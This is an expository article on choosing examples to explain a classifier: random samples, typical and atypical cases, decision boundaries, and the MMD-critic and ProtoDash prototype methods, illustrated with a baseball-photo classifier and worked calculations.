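# Choosing examples that explain a classifier: typical cases, atypical cases and the decision boundary

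## What it takes to explain a classifier by showing cases

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of several categories. It might label an email as spam or not spam, or a photograph as one of a thousand kinds of object. Many classifiers are neural networks with millions of internal numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a given input received its label. One way to explain such a classifier is to show a person a handful of inputs with the labels it gives them, and rely on that person to generalise from these examples. This method works for images, text and tables, and it requires no access to the model's internals. The hard part is choosing the examples, because a person will look at perhaps ten or twenty and a data set may hold millions.

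### A baseball classifier

Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, used a classifier that sorts photographs by whether they are related to baseball. Their collection held 9,023 photographs, 4,750 of them about baseball (games, stadiums, baseball cards) and the rest mostly of other sports. A neural network turns each photograph into a list of 4,096 numbers. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that each cast a vote, then uses the list to classify the photograph, and it is right more than 90% of the time.

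The list of numbers is the photograph's embedding. The share of trees that vote for baseball can serve as a score, s(x), between 0 and 1 for a photograph x. The simplest rule labels the photograph "baseball" whenever s(x) is above 0.5. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the score crosses 0.5 and the label changes. The label doesn't show how far the score is from 0.5. Photographs with scores of 0.51 and 0.99 are both labeled "baseball", though a slightly different crop might change the label of the first.

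Judging whether two photographs are similar requires a measure of distance, usually the straight-line distance between their embeddings, ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖, where e(x) is the embedding of x. Raw pixels can also be compared, but *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey by Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), points out that distances between raw inputs describe the data more than the model. Glasgow and colleagues used embeddings but first reduced the 4,096 numbers in each to two with t-SNE, a technique for mapping complicated data, and took the photographs closest on the map as neighbours. Many photographs had neighbours from the other category. The learner also sees only the pictures and has to guess in what respect they are alike. Given two red, round objects, a person may think that the colour matters when the model relies on the shape.

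Success is measured by fidelity, which is how often the learner correctly predicts the classifier's label. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) uses the word for how well an explanation method reproduces a model's decisions, which compares two programs. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) also applies it to people and distinguishes it from accuracy. Someone who predicts the correct label for every photograph has perfect accuracy but poor fidelity if the classifier makes many mistakes.

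Fidelity is surprisingly hard to achieve. In the baseball study, 149 people predicted the classifier's answer for 60 photographs, in three blocks of twenty, and learned its actual answer after each one. The researchers had picked the photographs so that the classifier was wrong on six in every block. A person who recognised baseball and followed the naive rule that the classifier was always right would have scored 14 out of 20 in each block. The participants who saw only the photographs recognised baseball about 98% of the time, yet they averaged 12.0, 13.4 and 12.8, so even after 60 labelled cases they had not matched the naive rule. A second group also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbours in the last two blocks and averaged 13.9 and 14.3. These scores were higher than the first group's in both blocks, but slightly below the naive rule in the second and only slightly above it in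 the third.

### What the learner needs to grasp

"Understanding the classifier" can mean several things, and different cases help with each. In *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021) use the term "target inference" for what the learner should come to know, and they ask anyone who builds an explanation to state it explicitly.

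The target of the explanation may be what defines a category for the model, such as whether "baseball" means bats and gloves or a certain kind of field. One of the more successful participants in the baseball study started with bats and gloves but came to believe that the field and the uniforms mattered more. The model's version of a category can also include things that no person would put in it. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) tested an image classifier on sixty photographs that it had labelled as Siberian huskies. Pasting a person into the bottom right corner of each photograph lowered the score for "Siberian husky" from 0.377 to 0.265, level with the score for "Alaskan malamute".

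The aim may instead be to show where the boundary between two categories runs. Yang, Folke and Shafto give the example of a chief radiologist who must decide which scans to leave to a classifier and which to pass to a colleague. She can know which tumours the model treats as typical and still not know how it will classify a faint one. She needs to know where the model's boundary runs, especially where it differs from the true one.

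A doctor with one patient has a narrower question and wants to know why the classifier labeled this scan as cancer, so the target of the explanation is a single label. The answer often still involves the decision boundary, because a good way to explain one label is to show cases from both sides of the part of the boundary nearest the scan.

### The kinds of example

Poché and colleagues sort examples by where they lie in relation to the boundary and to the input the learner is asking about. Nearest neighbours are the cases most similar to that input, and they explain its label by showing what it resembles. Prototypes are typical cases selected by an algorithm to represent a category or a whole data set, so they suit a learner who wants to know what the category is like. A counterfactual is the closest case with a different label, and it lies just across the boundary. A semi-factual is a case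 that differs from the input as much as possible while keeping the same label, which gives an idea of how much the input can change without crossing the boundary. Influential training cases are those whose removal from the training data would change the model most, and they help explain why the boundary lies where it does.

With h(x) for the label that the classifier gives to x, two of these have compact definitions:

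counterfactual(x) = the x′ with h(x′) ≠ h(x) that makes dist(x, x′) smallest

semi-factual(x) = the x′ with h(x′) = h(x) that makes dist(x, x′) largest

A case far from any decision boundary could meet the literal definition of a semi-factual. Poché and colleagues therefore add that a semi-factual should lie in the direction of the nearest boundary and close to it.

In the baseball study, nearest neighbours improved predictions when most of them belonged to the category that the classifier was about to name, and worsened predictions when few of them did. They also disturbed people's own judgement. Participants who saw neighbours had named 98.9% of the photographs correctly in the first block, before the neighbours appeared, but got 92.4% and 93.4% right in the next two. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) cites work from 2004 which found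 that cases near a boundary often give more insight than the closest ones. *Comparables XAI* (2026) cites a comparison of visual examples in which prototypes improved understanding and trust, while counterfactuals revealed the model's limitations. This is roughly what the definitions would lead one to expect, though a single comparison is limited evidence.

### The model's labels and the true ones

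The cases shown to the learner have to carry the labels that the classifier gives, not the true labels that come with most data sets. For an accurate classifier the two agree nearly everywhere, but where they differ, the true label would mislead the learner about what the classifier does.

In a well-known example, *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier on twenty photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On sixty other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal. The study then showed people ten photographs with the classifier's labels, including one wolf without snow labeled "husky" and one husky in snow labeled "wolf".

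If the same ten photographs had carried their true labels, they would have been consistent with a classifier that recognises wolves, and the wolf without snow would have been evidence against a snow detector. With the classifier's labels, only the two misclassified photographs distinguish a snow detector from a wolf detector. Even with those labels, a little more than half of the participants did not mention snow, and more than a third said that they trusted the classifier.

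People also seem to expect, most of the time, that a classifier will give the label they would give themselves. Correctly labelled examples would only reinforce this expectation, but an example of an error can weaken it. Yang, Vong and colleagues showed participants a photograph and asked which of two labels an image classifier had given it. One photograph shows a barn that the classifier labelled "flagpole". The 76 participants who received no explanation predicted the label correctly on 85% of the trials where the classifier was right and on 33% of those where it was wrong. Their overall fidelity was about 50%, because the experiment contained twice as many errors as correct answers.

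The same goes for counterfactuals. The rater instructions in *iFlip* (2026), a paper on edited news sentences, define a counterfactual as the smallest edit that changes a model's prediction, which they distinguish from the true label.

True labels are useful when the learner can't be expected to know the right answers. Yang, Folke and Shafto distinguish an auditor, who knows the right answers and wants to know what the system will do, from someone who works alongside a system that may be right more often than they are. The second person needs to learn about the world as well as the model, so it makes sense to show them both the true label and the model's label, as long as they can tell which is which.

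### What people bring to a category

The learner's existing categories have a structure. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, asked 400 students to list the attributes of members of six everyday categories, with twenty members in each. The vehicles, for instance, ranged from car and truck to skates, wheelbarrow and elevator. They weighted each attribute by the number of members that had it, then added up the weights for each member. These sums correlated strongly with other people's ratings, on a seven-point scale, of how well each member fitted their idea of the category, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had two. In further experiments, they found that typical members also share the fewest attributes with rival categories.

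Typicality comes in degrees and reflects how much a case resembles the rest of its category. Rosch reports in *Principles of Categorization* that people confirm more quickly that a typical member belongs to a category, and that they learn typical members sooner. She also reports that people agree about how good an example is, even in categories whose boundaries they dispute.

People can disagree considerably about what belongs to a category. In *Natural categories*, thirty Princeton undergraduates judged whether items belonged to given categories, then did so again in a later session. On items of intermediate typicality, such as whether bookends are furniture, they disagreed with one another and frequently with their own earlier answers. A penguin is also a poor example of its category, but nobody doubts that it is a bird. An atypical case may therefore lie near a boundary, like the bookends,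 or well inside it, like the penguin, so looking for atypical cases will not necessarily reveal the boundary.

How do people store all this? On the prototype account they keep a summary of each category, something like an average member, and put a new item in the category whose summary it resembles most. On the exemplar account they keep the individual members they have met and compare the new item with all of them, with the more similar ones counting for more. (The word "prototype" is a nuisance here. In this psychological sense it is a summary in someone's head; in machine learning it is usually an actual case that an algorithm has picked out.)

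The two accounts imply different choices of cases. If learners average the cases they see, an atypical case shifts the average towards itself, so a few central cases may teach more than a varied set. If they remember individual cases, an atypical one does less harm and shows them what that part of the category is like. The typicality findings fit both accounts, because a typical item is close to both the average and many remembered members. Rosch says explicitly that her results constrain theories of how people represent categories but do not single one out.

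### The order of the work

The first step in explaining a classifier with examples is to set a specific goal. "Predict which pictures of other sports it will mistake for baseball" narrows down which photographs to show, whereas "understand the baseball classifier" is too vague to guide the choice.

The next requirement is a pool of candidate cases from which to choose the teaching set. Someone has to run the classifier on the whole pool to get its labels, and preferably its scores. The pool limits what the teaching set can show. For example, if it contains no photographs of cricket, no selection method can show the learner what the classifier does with them.

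Someone then chooses the cases by how typical they are, by how close they are to the decision boundary, or by using a learner model, which is a formal model of how a person draws conclusions from examples. Yang, Folke and Shafto argue that every method of explanation contains a learner model, even if its designers never wrote one down. For example, a method that picks the cases nearest to the average makes sense for a learner who averages the examples. They also argue that a wrong learner model leads to unreliable and confusing explanations.

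After choosing the cases, the teacher must still decide whether to show easy or hard ones first, whether to show them one at a time or side by side, and whether to include the score. The learner then takes a test by predicting the classifier's labels for inputs that were not in the teaching set. For the baseball classifier, the test would use new photographs and include enough of the classifier's mistakes that a person could not do well just by reporting what is in each picture.

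## What a random sample of cases shows and what it misses

Once the classifier has labelled the candidate pool, the easiest way to get a teaching set is to draw cases from the pool at random. This requires no model of the learner and no measure of similarity, and for some purposes it works better than any more complex method.

### What random cases get right

In a random sample, each kind of case appears on average as often as it does in the pool. If the classifier gets one photograph in ten wrong, about one in ten of the sampled photographs will be an error, of the sort users ordinarily run into. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey of how researchers study language models, similarly notes that test sets drawn from ordinary text keep the natural frequency of each phenomenon, which makes them useful for measuring how a system does in the average case.

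Random sampling also keeps the developer's bias out of the selection, as long as they show the first sample drawn rather than the nicest of several. A developer who picks ten examples by hand may pick ten successes, perhaps without meaning to.

A random sample matches the classifier's error rate only on average. If a classifier is wrong on 10% of its inputs, twenty random cases will contain two errors on average, but 12% of such samples will contain none (0.9²⁰ = 0.12) and another 13% will contain four or more. One sentence stating the rate measured over thousands of cases conveys it better than twenty examples do, so the examples should show what the errors look like.

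### How many random cases it takes to find a threshold

A simple classifier from Zhu's *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* shows how slowly random cases reveal a boundary. Each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the classifier labels it white if it is below a threshold θ and black otherwise. The learner knows there is a single threshold but not where it is. From labelled cases, the learner can infer only that θ lies between the highest white case and the lowest black one.

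Suppose that n cases fall uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The chance that none of them lands within a distance t below θ is (1 − t)ⁿ. Integrating this over t gives the expected distance from θ down to the nearest white case, which is about 1/(n + 1). The distance up to the nearest black case is the same on average, so

expected gap ≈ 2/(n + 1)

unless θ is very close to 0 or 1. Twenty random cases leave a gap of 0.095, almost a tenth of the whole scale. To narrow it to 0.01 takes about 200 cases. (Zhu puts the gap at 1/(n + 1), which is the average distance between neighbouring cases. The gap around a fixed threshold is about twice that, because the threshold is more likely to fall in a wide gap than in a narrow one. Either way, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n.)

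A learner who can choose which cases to have labeled does far better. They ask about 0.5, then about the middle of whichever half contains θ, and so on. Each answer halves the gap, so seven questions reduce it to 1/128 (about 0.008). A teacher who already knows θ needs only two cases, one just below it and one just above.

How much this matters depends on the learner's task. Someone who has seen twenty random cases and guesses that the threshold is in the middle of the gap will be off by about 0.024 on average, and so will predict the wrong label for only about 2.4% of new random inputs. That is high fidelity by most standards. But the errors all fall close to the threshold, where the radiologist needs accurate predictions to decide which faint tumours to leave to the classifier.

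The example also assumes that inputs are spread evenly. If cases near the threshold are only a fifth as common as elsewhere, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes about 1,000 random cases instead of 200. A single threshold is a point, but the boundary between two categories of photograph is a surface in a space with many dimensions, so the learner faces the same problem of locating the boundary along each stretch of that surface.

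Zhu adds that random cases make poor teaching examples even when the target is an average. Suppose a doctor wants to know the average size of the tumours that a classifier labels malignant. The answer is 10 mm, but she starts out believing it is 4 mm, as firmly as if she had already seen two tumours of that size. Four random tumours are unlikely to average exactly 10 mm, and even if they did, they would move her estimate only to (2 × 4 + 4 × 10)/6 = 8 mm. A teacher who knew her starting belief would show her four tumours averaging 13 mm, which would bring her estimate to 10 mm. This works only if she takes the four tumours for an ordinary sample, which is how Zhu's learners treat whatever they see.

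### The chance of missing a small group

Random samples often leave out small groups altogether. If a group makes up a share p of the pool, the probability that n random cases include none of it is (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Share of the pool | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 2% | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.61 |

If baseball cards made up 5% of the photographs, a random sample of ten would include no cards 60% of the time. The sample would need 59 photographs to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

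Ten random cases have an 82% chance of missing a zone around the decision boundary that holds 2% of the pool. Even if one falls in the zone, its label alone doesn't show how close it is to the boundary. A pair of cases from the zone, one on each side of the boundary, would show this, but if each side holds half the zone, ten random cases have less than a 1% chance of including such a pair.

### What ordinary test sets contain

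For some classifiers, fewer than 2% of cases are ambiguous. *Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) searched the test sets of MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) for images that were ambiguous to its classifiers, meaning that two categories each received a confidence between 40% and 60%. It found 12 among 10,000 digits, covering only 10 of the 45 possible pairs of digits, and 162 among 10,000 pictures of clothes. A random sample of twenty digits would have about a 2% chance of including even one ambiguous case.

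They also looked for confident errors, where the classifier assigned at least 85% confidence to a category other than the data set's label. There were 84 among the digits and 802 among the clothes. They checked all 84 digits by eye and found that in 60 of them the classifier was right and the label was wrong. That leaves 24 real confident errors in 10,000 images. For the clothes, they checked 93 of the errors and attributed 42 to the data set.

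A random sample may miss some kinds of error entirely. A third collection, CLEVR, contains computer-drawn scenes of simple objects. Its 15,000 test images included none in which the classifier detected, with high confidence, two cylinders that weren't there. Booth and colleagues produced such scenes by searching for inputs that gave the classifier a chosen level of confidence.

The shortage of ambiguous cases is partly due to the classifier. Booth and colleagues rarely managed to generate sharp, realistic digits that their classifier scored as ambiguous. They then trained a second classifier to give ambiguous scores, and the same search succeeded for all ten pairs of digits they tried. They concluded that the first classifier seldom gives ambiguous scores to realistic images. If so, a random sample with no ambiguous digits fairly represents how often they occur, but it doesn't show where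 the boundary is.

People who build test sets often make the shortage of ambiguous cases worse. Aroyo and Paritosh (2021), in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, say that many evaluation sets consist of easy items, such as photographs whose subject is obvious, and lack the ambiguity of the real world. There is usually a good reason to leave out ambiguous items, because a test needs right answers. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of hand-built test cases for hate-speech detectors, started with 3,901 cases. On 22 of them, fewer than four of the five annotators agreed with the intended label. Its designers removed these and every other case made from the same templates, 173 in all. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used an automatic filter to remove ambiguous questions from a test of language models. In a check on 400 questions, the filter removed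 45 of the 56 that a human reader found ambiguous, along with 73 clear ones.

A case that people dispute need not be close to the classifier's boundary, and people can easily read some of the digits that were ambiguous to Booth and colleagues' classifier. But disputed cases and cases near the boundary seem to overlap. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) tested classifiers of offensive language on items grouped by how far annotators agreed about them. Performance fell sharply as agreement fell, and the best score on the most disputed items was 0.574, where the maximum is 1. According to the paper, a system may score well on a test simply because the test contains few difficult examples. A random sample from such a test would also give a learner too favourable an impression of the classifier.

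### When to draw at random

Random cases are a safe way to estimate how often something happens, though not always the most precise. To estimate a classifier's accuracy, someone can draw random cases, check them and report the share it gets right. If they use the model's own scores to pick the cases, the share in the sample no longer matches the share in the population. *Active Testing* (2021) corrects for this by weighting each chosen case, and it estimates the error more precisely than the same number of random cases would. However, a person looking at examples can't be expected to apply these weights as a program can.

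Random sampling also lets an audit estimate how common mistakes are. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) drew 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects in a popular multiple-choice test for language models and checked them by hand for mistakes. A deliberate hunt would find more mistakes for the same effort but couldn't provide that estimate. In a contest that Aroyo and Paritosh announced, people searched a public collection for photographs that models confidently mislabel. According to *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (2023), ten people submitted 13,683 valid pairs of image and label, where "valid" means only that the label was on the contest's list. Even if every pair had been a confirmed error, the total would not give the error rate for the collection.

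Experiments on explanations also need random cases for comparison. If people predict a classifier's output better after seeing ten carefully chosen examples, they might have improved as much after seeing any ten. Researchers can measure how much the choice of examples helped by adding a control group that sees ten random ones. Some of the experiments on typical cases and on Bayesian teaching include such a group.

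### How chosen cases distort frequencies

A teaching set with many errors and boundary cases shows the learner things that a random sample misses, but it also makes those cases look more common than they are. Anyone who judged the baseball classifier's accuracy from the photographs in that study would have put it at 70%, when it was above 90%.

The distortion can be harder to spot when the learner is trying to work out which conditions go with errors. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of photographs, and 80% of its errors but only 20% of its correct answers are on photographs taken at night. A teacher shows ten errors and ten correct answers. The learner sees ten night photographs, eight from the errors and two from the correct answers, and concludes that the classifier is wrong 80% of the time at night. In a pool of 1,000 photographs, though, the classifier would be wrong on 40 of the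 230 night photographs, or 17%.

Fiedler, Brinkmann and colleagues (1999) studied this kind of mistake in *A Sampling Approach to Biases in Conditional Probability Judgments*. When people sampled by the outcome (in the example, whether the classifier was wrong), the rare outcome appeared far too often in their samples, and they overestimated its probability. When they sampled by the condition (whether the photograph was taken at night), the samples preserved the true probability, and their estimates were quite accurate. Fiedler and colleagues report that people accurately tracked the cases they saw but didn't understand how their way of sampling had affected which cases those were. This suggests teaching people how often the classifier fails at night by showing them a random sample of night photographs and what it does with each.

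Psychological evidence suggests that warning readers that errors are over-represented in the chosen examples may not be enough. *Beware of samples! A cognitive-ecological sampling approach to judgment biases* (2000) argues that people lack the ability to understand and correct for the way a sample came about. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* found that repeating an argument strongly influenced people's judgements, sometimes even after a warning about repetition. Judging repeated arguments is quite different from looking at a classifier's errors, so a clearly stated error rate may still help, but nobody should assume that it cancels the impression left by the examples.

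Letting learners choose their own examples may not solve the problem either. In *The impact of distribution properties on sampling behavior*, people sampling from skewed distributions chose too many rare outcomes, which shifted the averages they saw. The errors were smaller when they could take twenty samples instead of ten.

Choosing hard cases makes them more common in a sample and can also make the sample more contentious. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examined a procedure that filters out examples that are easy for a model. The stronger the model used for filtering, the less annotators agreed about the remaining examples. A learner who saw only those examples would overestimate how contentious ordinary cases are.

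### What "random" means in a given study

Studies use the word "random" for several different procedures. The calculations above assume that every case in the pool is equally likely to be selected. The audit of the multiple-choice test drew the same number of cases from each subject, regardless of its size, so its overall error rate would need reweighting to describe the whole test. Booth and colleagues checked ten random confident errors per category of clothing, or all of them if there were fewer than ten. One of the test sets in *Five Psycholinguistic Characteristics for Better Interaction with Users* (2020) combines 500 random items on which annotators agreed with 500 random items on which they disagreed, so its share of disputed items is fixed at half regardless of how common they are in ordinary text.

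Drawing equally from each group is often sensible for teaching because it includes every group, provided that someone knows the groups beforehand. But the sample is then partly chosen rather than purely random. A new selection method that beats a purely random sample might do no better than a random sample with equal numbers from each group, so it matters which of the two a study uses for comparison.

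Sometimes a study picks categories at random instead of cases. In *ProDG* (2026), which explains image classifiers with generated pictures of typical parts, participants chose which of two explanations better matched an image. One started from the names of the categories that the image activated most strongly, and the other from the names of randomly picked categories. If participants choose the first, that shows the explanation is related to the image, but not whether it would do better than a few random photographs from the right category.

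## Choosing typical and atypical cases of a category

A random sample of ten photographs may include no baseball cards, and half of it may be nearly identical shots of a pitcher. To avoid this, one can score every case in the candidate pool by how typical it is and use the scores to choose. There are several ways to calculate typicality, and the most typical case can differ between them.

### Four typicality scores

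Suppose the baseball classifier has labelled six photographs "baseball", and an embedding reduces each to a single number. The three photographs of games are at 0, 0.5 and 1, the two of baseball cards are at 5 and 5.5, and the one of an empty stadium is at 9.

The simplest score is a case's distance from the category's mean. The mean here is 3.5, and the nearest case is the card at 5. But no photographs lie near 3.5, because the mean of the games and the cards resembles neither.

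Local density measures how many similar cases a photograph has around it. One way to calculate it is with a kernel, a function that turns the distance between two cases into a similarity. The kernel

k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²)

is 1 for identical cases, 0.78 for cases half a unit apart, 0.37 for cases one unit apart and practically zero beyond three units. Averaging a photograph's similarity to all six, itself included, gives the highest score to the game at 0.5. The family-resemblance score of Rosch and Mervis works in the same way, since it equals the number of attributes an item shares with each member, added up over all the members.

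The k-medoids method picks k actual cases that minimize the total distance from each case to its nearest pick. With one pick, the game at 1 and the card at 5 tie for the smallest total. With two picks, the best choice is the cases at 0.5 and 5.5.

The classifier's confidence can also serve as a typicality score. If the category's boundary is at −1 and confidence grows with distance from it, the empty stadium at 9 ranks as the most typical photograph, even though it resembles none of the others.

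| Case | Distance to the mean | Average similarity | Total distance to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (game) | 3.5 | 0.36 | 21 |
| 0.5 (game) | 3.0 | **0.43** | 19 |
| 1 (game) | 2.5 | 0.36 | **18** |
| 5 (card) | **1.5** | 0.30 | **18** |
| 5.5 (card) | 2.0 | 0.30 | 19 |
| 9 (stadium) | 5.5 | 0.17 | 33 |

If a category forms one compact cluster, choosing by the mean, density or k-medoids usually gives the same cases. They give different cases when the category has several clusters, as "baseball" does here. Choosing by confidence also depends on the classifier, not only on where the cases lie. If a classifier detects snow instead of wolves, the pictures it labels "wolf" most confidently would be the snowiest ones, which the learner needs to see to understand the classifier.

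### Ranking single cases or choosing a set

The three highest-scoring cases are often nearly identical. Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026), in *What Makes a Good Example?*, showed this with three invented species, each a series of pictures that morph from one creature into another. They measured similarity with two image networks, ResNet-50 and ViT, and placed each picture on a scale from 0 to 1. With ResNet-50, the three pictures most similar on average to the rest of their species had mean positions of 0.44, 0.50 and 0.55 across the three species.

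Another rule scored whole sets by how similar each picture was to its nearest chosen one. This is k-medoids with similarity in place of distance, and it picked 0, 0.50 and 0.88. A third rule picked pictures as different from one another as possible. It chose 0, 0.11 and 1, which leaves out the middle of the species.

Qiu and colleagues also asked 24 adults which pictures they would use to teach someone the species. When the adults could pick only one, they chose the midpoint in 26% of trials and each of the two ends in 12.5%. The most popular pair was the two ends, and the most popular trio added the midpoint. The rules that scored whole sets for how well they represented the species, with or without a bonus for diversity, matched these choices more closely than typicality or diversity alone. Nobody was taught with the pictures, so the study doesn't show which sets teach best.

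### How MMD-critic chooses prototypes

*Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) introduced MMD-critic, the best-known method for choosing both typical and atypical cases. It first picks typical cases, called prototypes, that together represent the data. It then picks atypical cases, called criticisms, from the parts of the data that the prototypes represent badly.

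The name comes from the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how differently two sets of cases are distributed. For a category X of n cases and a set S of m prototypes, it is

MMD²(X, S) = (1/n²) Σ k(x, x′) − (2/nm) Σ k(x, z) + (1/m²) Σ k(z, z′)

where x and x′ run over all the cases and z and z′ over all the prototypes. The three terms are the average similarity within the category, twice the average similarity between the category and the prototypes, and the average similarity within the prototypes. If the prototypes have the same distribution as the category, the terms cancel and the result is zero.

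The first term doesn't depend on the prototypes, so making MMD² as small as possible is the same as making the following objective as large as possible:

J(S) = (2/nm) Σ k(x, z) − (1/m²) Σ k(z, z′)

In a talk also titled *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, Jitkrittum (2017) calls the two parts relevance and redundancy. Relevance is high when the prototypes resemble many cases, and redundancy is high when the prototypes resemble one another.

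Trying every possible set would take far too long for a large pool, so MMD-critic selects greedily. It adds whichever case gives the highest J, keeps it, and repeats until it has as many prototypes as the user asked for. For the six photographs, the first prototype is the one with the highest average similarity, 0.5. The candidates for second place compare as follows:

| Second prototype | Relevance | Redundancy | J |
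|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 (another game) | 0.784 | 0.889 | −0.105 |
| 5 or 5.5 (a card) | 0.723 | 0.500 | 0.223 |
| 9 (the stadium) | 0.593 | 0.500 | 0.093 |

A second game would have the highest relevance, but it is too similar to the first. The two cards tie to within a millionth, so the choice between them is arbitrary. If we choose the card at 5, the prototypes are 0.5 and 5, one from each cluster.

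Greedy selection comes with a guarantee that J will be at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the highest value that any set of the same size could reach. The guarantee requires that adding a prototype never lowers J and that each addition helps less when there are more prototypes already. According to Jitkrittum, J has both properties if each case's similarities to all the others add up to less than its similarity to itself, and if no two different cases have a similarity above

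k* / (n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3)

where k* is the similarity of a case to itself, here 1. With six cases, the limit is 1/273, or about 0.004. The games and the cards have neighbours with a similarity of 0.78, so the guarantee doesn't apply. It fails at the first step, in fact, because J starts at 0 for the empty set and falls to −0.15 with the first prototype. The greedy choice is still the best of the fifteen possible pairs, but nothing in the theory promised that.

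A narrow enough kernel would meet the condition but make the scores almost useless. For these photographs, the kernel would have to be about exp(−22.5(x − y)²), which would put the average similarities of all six between 0.167 and 0.168. With 10,000 cases, the similarity between any two could be at most about one in a trillion. Only very narrow Gaussian kernels (the type used here) meet the condition, although the documentation of Xplique, a software library that includes MMD-critic, recommends the Gaussian kernel as one that does. In practice, greedy selection is therefore a sensible rule of thumb.

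### How MMD-critic chooses criticisms

The criticisms come from the witness function, which compares how common cases of a certain kind are in the category with how common the prototypes make them look:

f(x) = (1/n) Σ k(x, x′) − (1/m) Σ k(x, z)

The witness function is positive where the prototypes under-represent the data and negative where they over-represent it. With prototypes 0.5 and 5, its value is −0.03 for the games at 0 and 1, −0.09 for the card at 5.5 and 0.167 for the stadium at 9. MMD-critic picks the case with the largest absolute value that isn't already a prototype, so the first criticism is the stadium.

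Using the absolute value means that a criticism can also come from a group the prototypes over-represent. If the user asks for two criticisms, the second is the card at 5.5, because one of the two prototypes is a card while only a third of the photographs are cards. But it looks much like the card already chosen, and the learner would learn little from it. Someone who wants only under-represented cases can restrict the choice to positive values.

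When MMD-critic chooses several criticisms, it adds a diversity term, log det K, to the sum of their absolute witness values. K is the table of similarities between the criticisms. For two criticisms with similarity k, the term equals log(1 − k²), which is 0 if they are unrelated and −0.93 if their similarity is 0.78. With this kernel, no absolute witness value can exceed 1, so the term almost rules out choosing near-duplicates.

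Whether a case becomes a prototype or a criticism can depend on how many prototypes the user requests. The stadium is a criticism when the limit is two, but it becomes the third prototype when the limit is three. In this method, a criticism is atypical relative to the chosen prototypes. It need not be close to the decision boundary, and the stadium is the farthest of the six cases from that boundary.

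### The pilot study

Kim and colleagues tested MMD-critic on four men in a pilot study with photographs of animals. Each question showed six related groups, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and asked which group a new photograph belonged to. Guessing would give the right answer one time in six. Each man answered 21 questions, the first three for practice, and the way the groups were presented varied. Jitkrittum reproduces the results:

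| Images shown for each group | Correct | Standard deviation | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 20% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 41% | 1.04 |
| Random sample of the same size | 55% | 38% | 1.31 |
| All images, 100 per breed | 56% | 33% | 1.86 |

The order is encouraging, but four participants are too few for a firm conclusion. They gave 72 scored answers. If these were split evenly among the four conditions, the top two rows differ by about two answers. The number of participants is also uncertain, because Kim and colleagues give it as three in their slides. Participants took about twenty seconds longer per question with criticisms than with prototypes alone.

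Reviewers for NIPS 2016, which accepted the paper, pointed out that it lacked a control condition with prototypes and a few randomly chosen extra images. People might have done as well with those, in which case the witness function added nothing. Another reviewer thought the criticism step looked like a method for finding outliers and objected that the paper did not compare it with any such method. Kim and colleagues list that comparison as future work in their slides.

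The pilot also had no classifier to explain. Participants had to name the group an animal really belonged to, so the results measure how well they learned the categories in the data. Measuring fidelity would have required asking them which label a model gave.

### Giving the prototypes weights

MMD-critic counts every prototype equally, so with prototypes 0.5 and 5 the cards appear as common as the games. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, removed this restriction by giving each prototype z a weight w that can't be negative. Their method makes the following as large as possible:

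l(w) = Σ w(z) μ(z) − ½ Σ w(z) w(z′) k(z, z′)

where μ(z) is the average similarity of z to the whole category. At each step, ProtoDash adds the case with the highest value of

μ(x) − Σ w(z) k(x, z)

and then recalculates all the weights. This expression is a weighted version of the witness function. The next prototype is therefore the case that the current prototypes most under-represent, which MMD-critic might have chosen as a criticism.

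From the six photographs, ProtoDash picks 0.5 first, then a card (with the same near-tie), then the stadium. Their weights are 0.43, 0.30 and 0.17, or 48%, 33% and 19% of the total, which is close to the actual shares of games, cards and stadiums (50%, 33% and 17%). A caption could therefore tell the learner that the first prototype represents about half the category, which would partly correct the distortion from showing one example of each kind.

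ProtoDash is guaranteed to reach a fraction of the optimal objective value for any symmetric positive definite kernel, including Gaussian kernels of any width. But that fraction depends on the data and shrinks towards zero as the pool fills with near-duplicates. Gurumoorthy and colleagues treat the cases with the smallest weights, or those farthest from the prototypes, as criticisms.

The method can also choose prototypes from one collection to represent another, so a hospital could find the public scans that best represent its private ones. In a test with a large retailer, Gurumoorthy and colleagues chose regular customers who best represented the members of its loyalty scheme. The following year, 83 of the 100 customers with the highest weights joined the scheme. In a test on handwritten digits, when one digit dominated the test set, a program that labelled each new digit by its nearest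 prototype did better with ProtoDash than with MMD-critic. These results show that the prototypes represent the data well, but no learner took part in either test.

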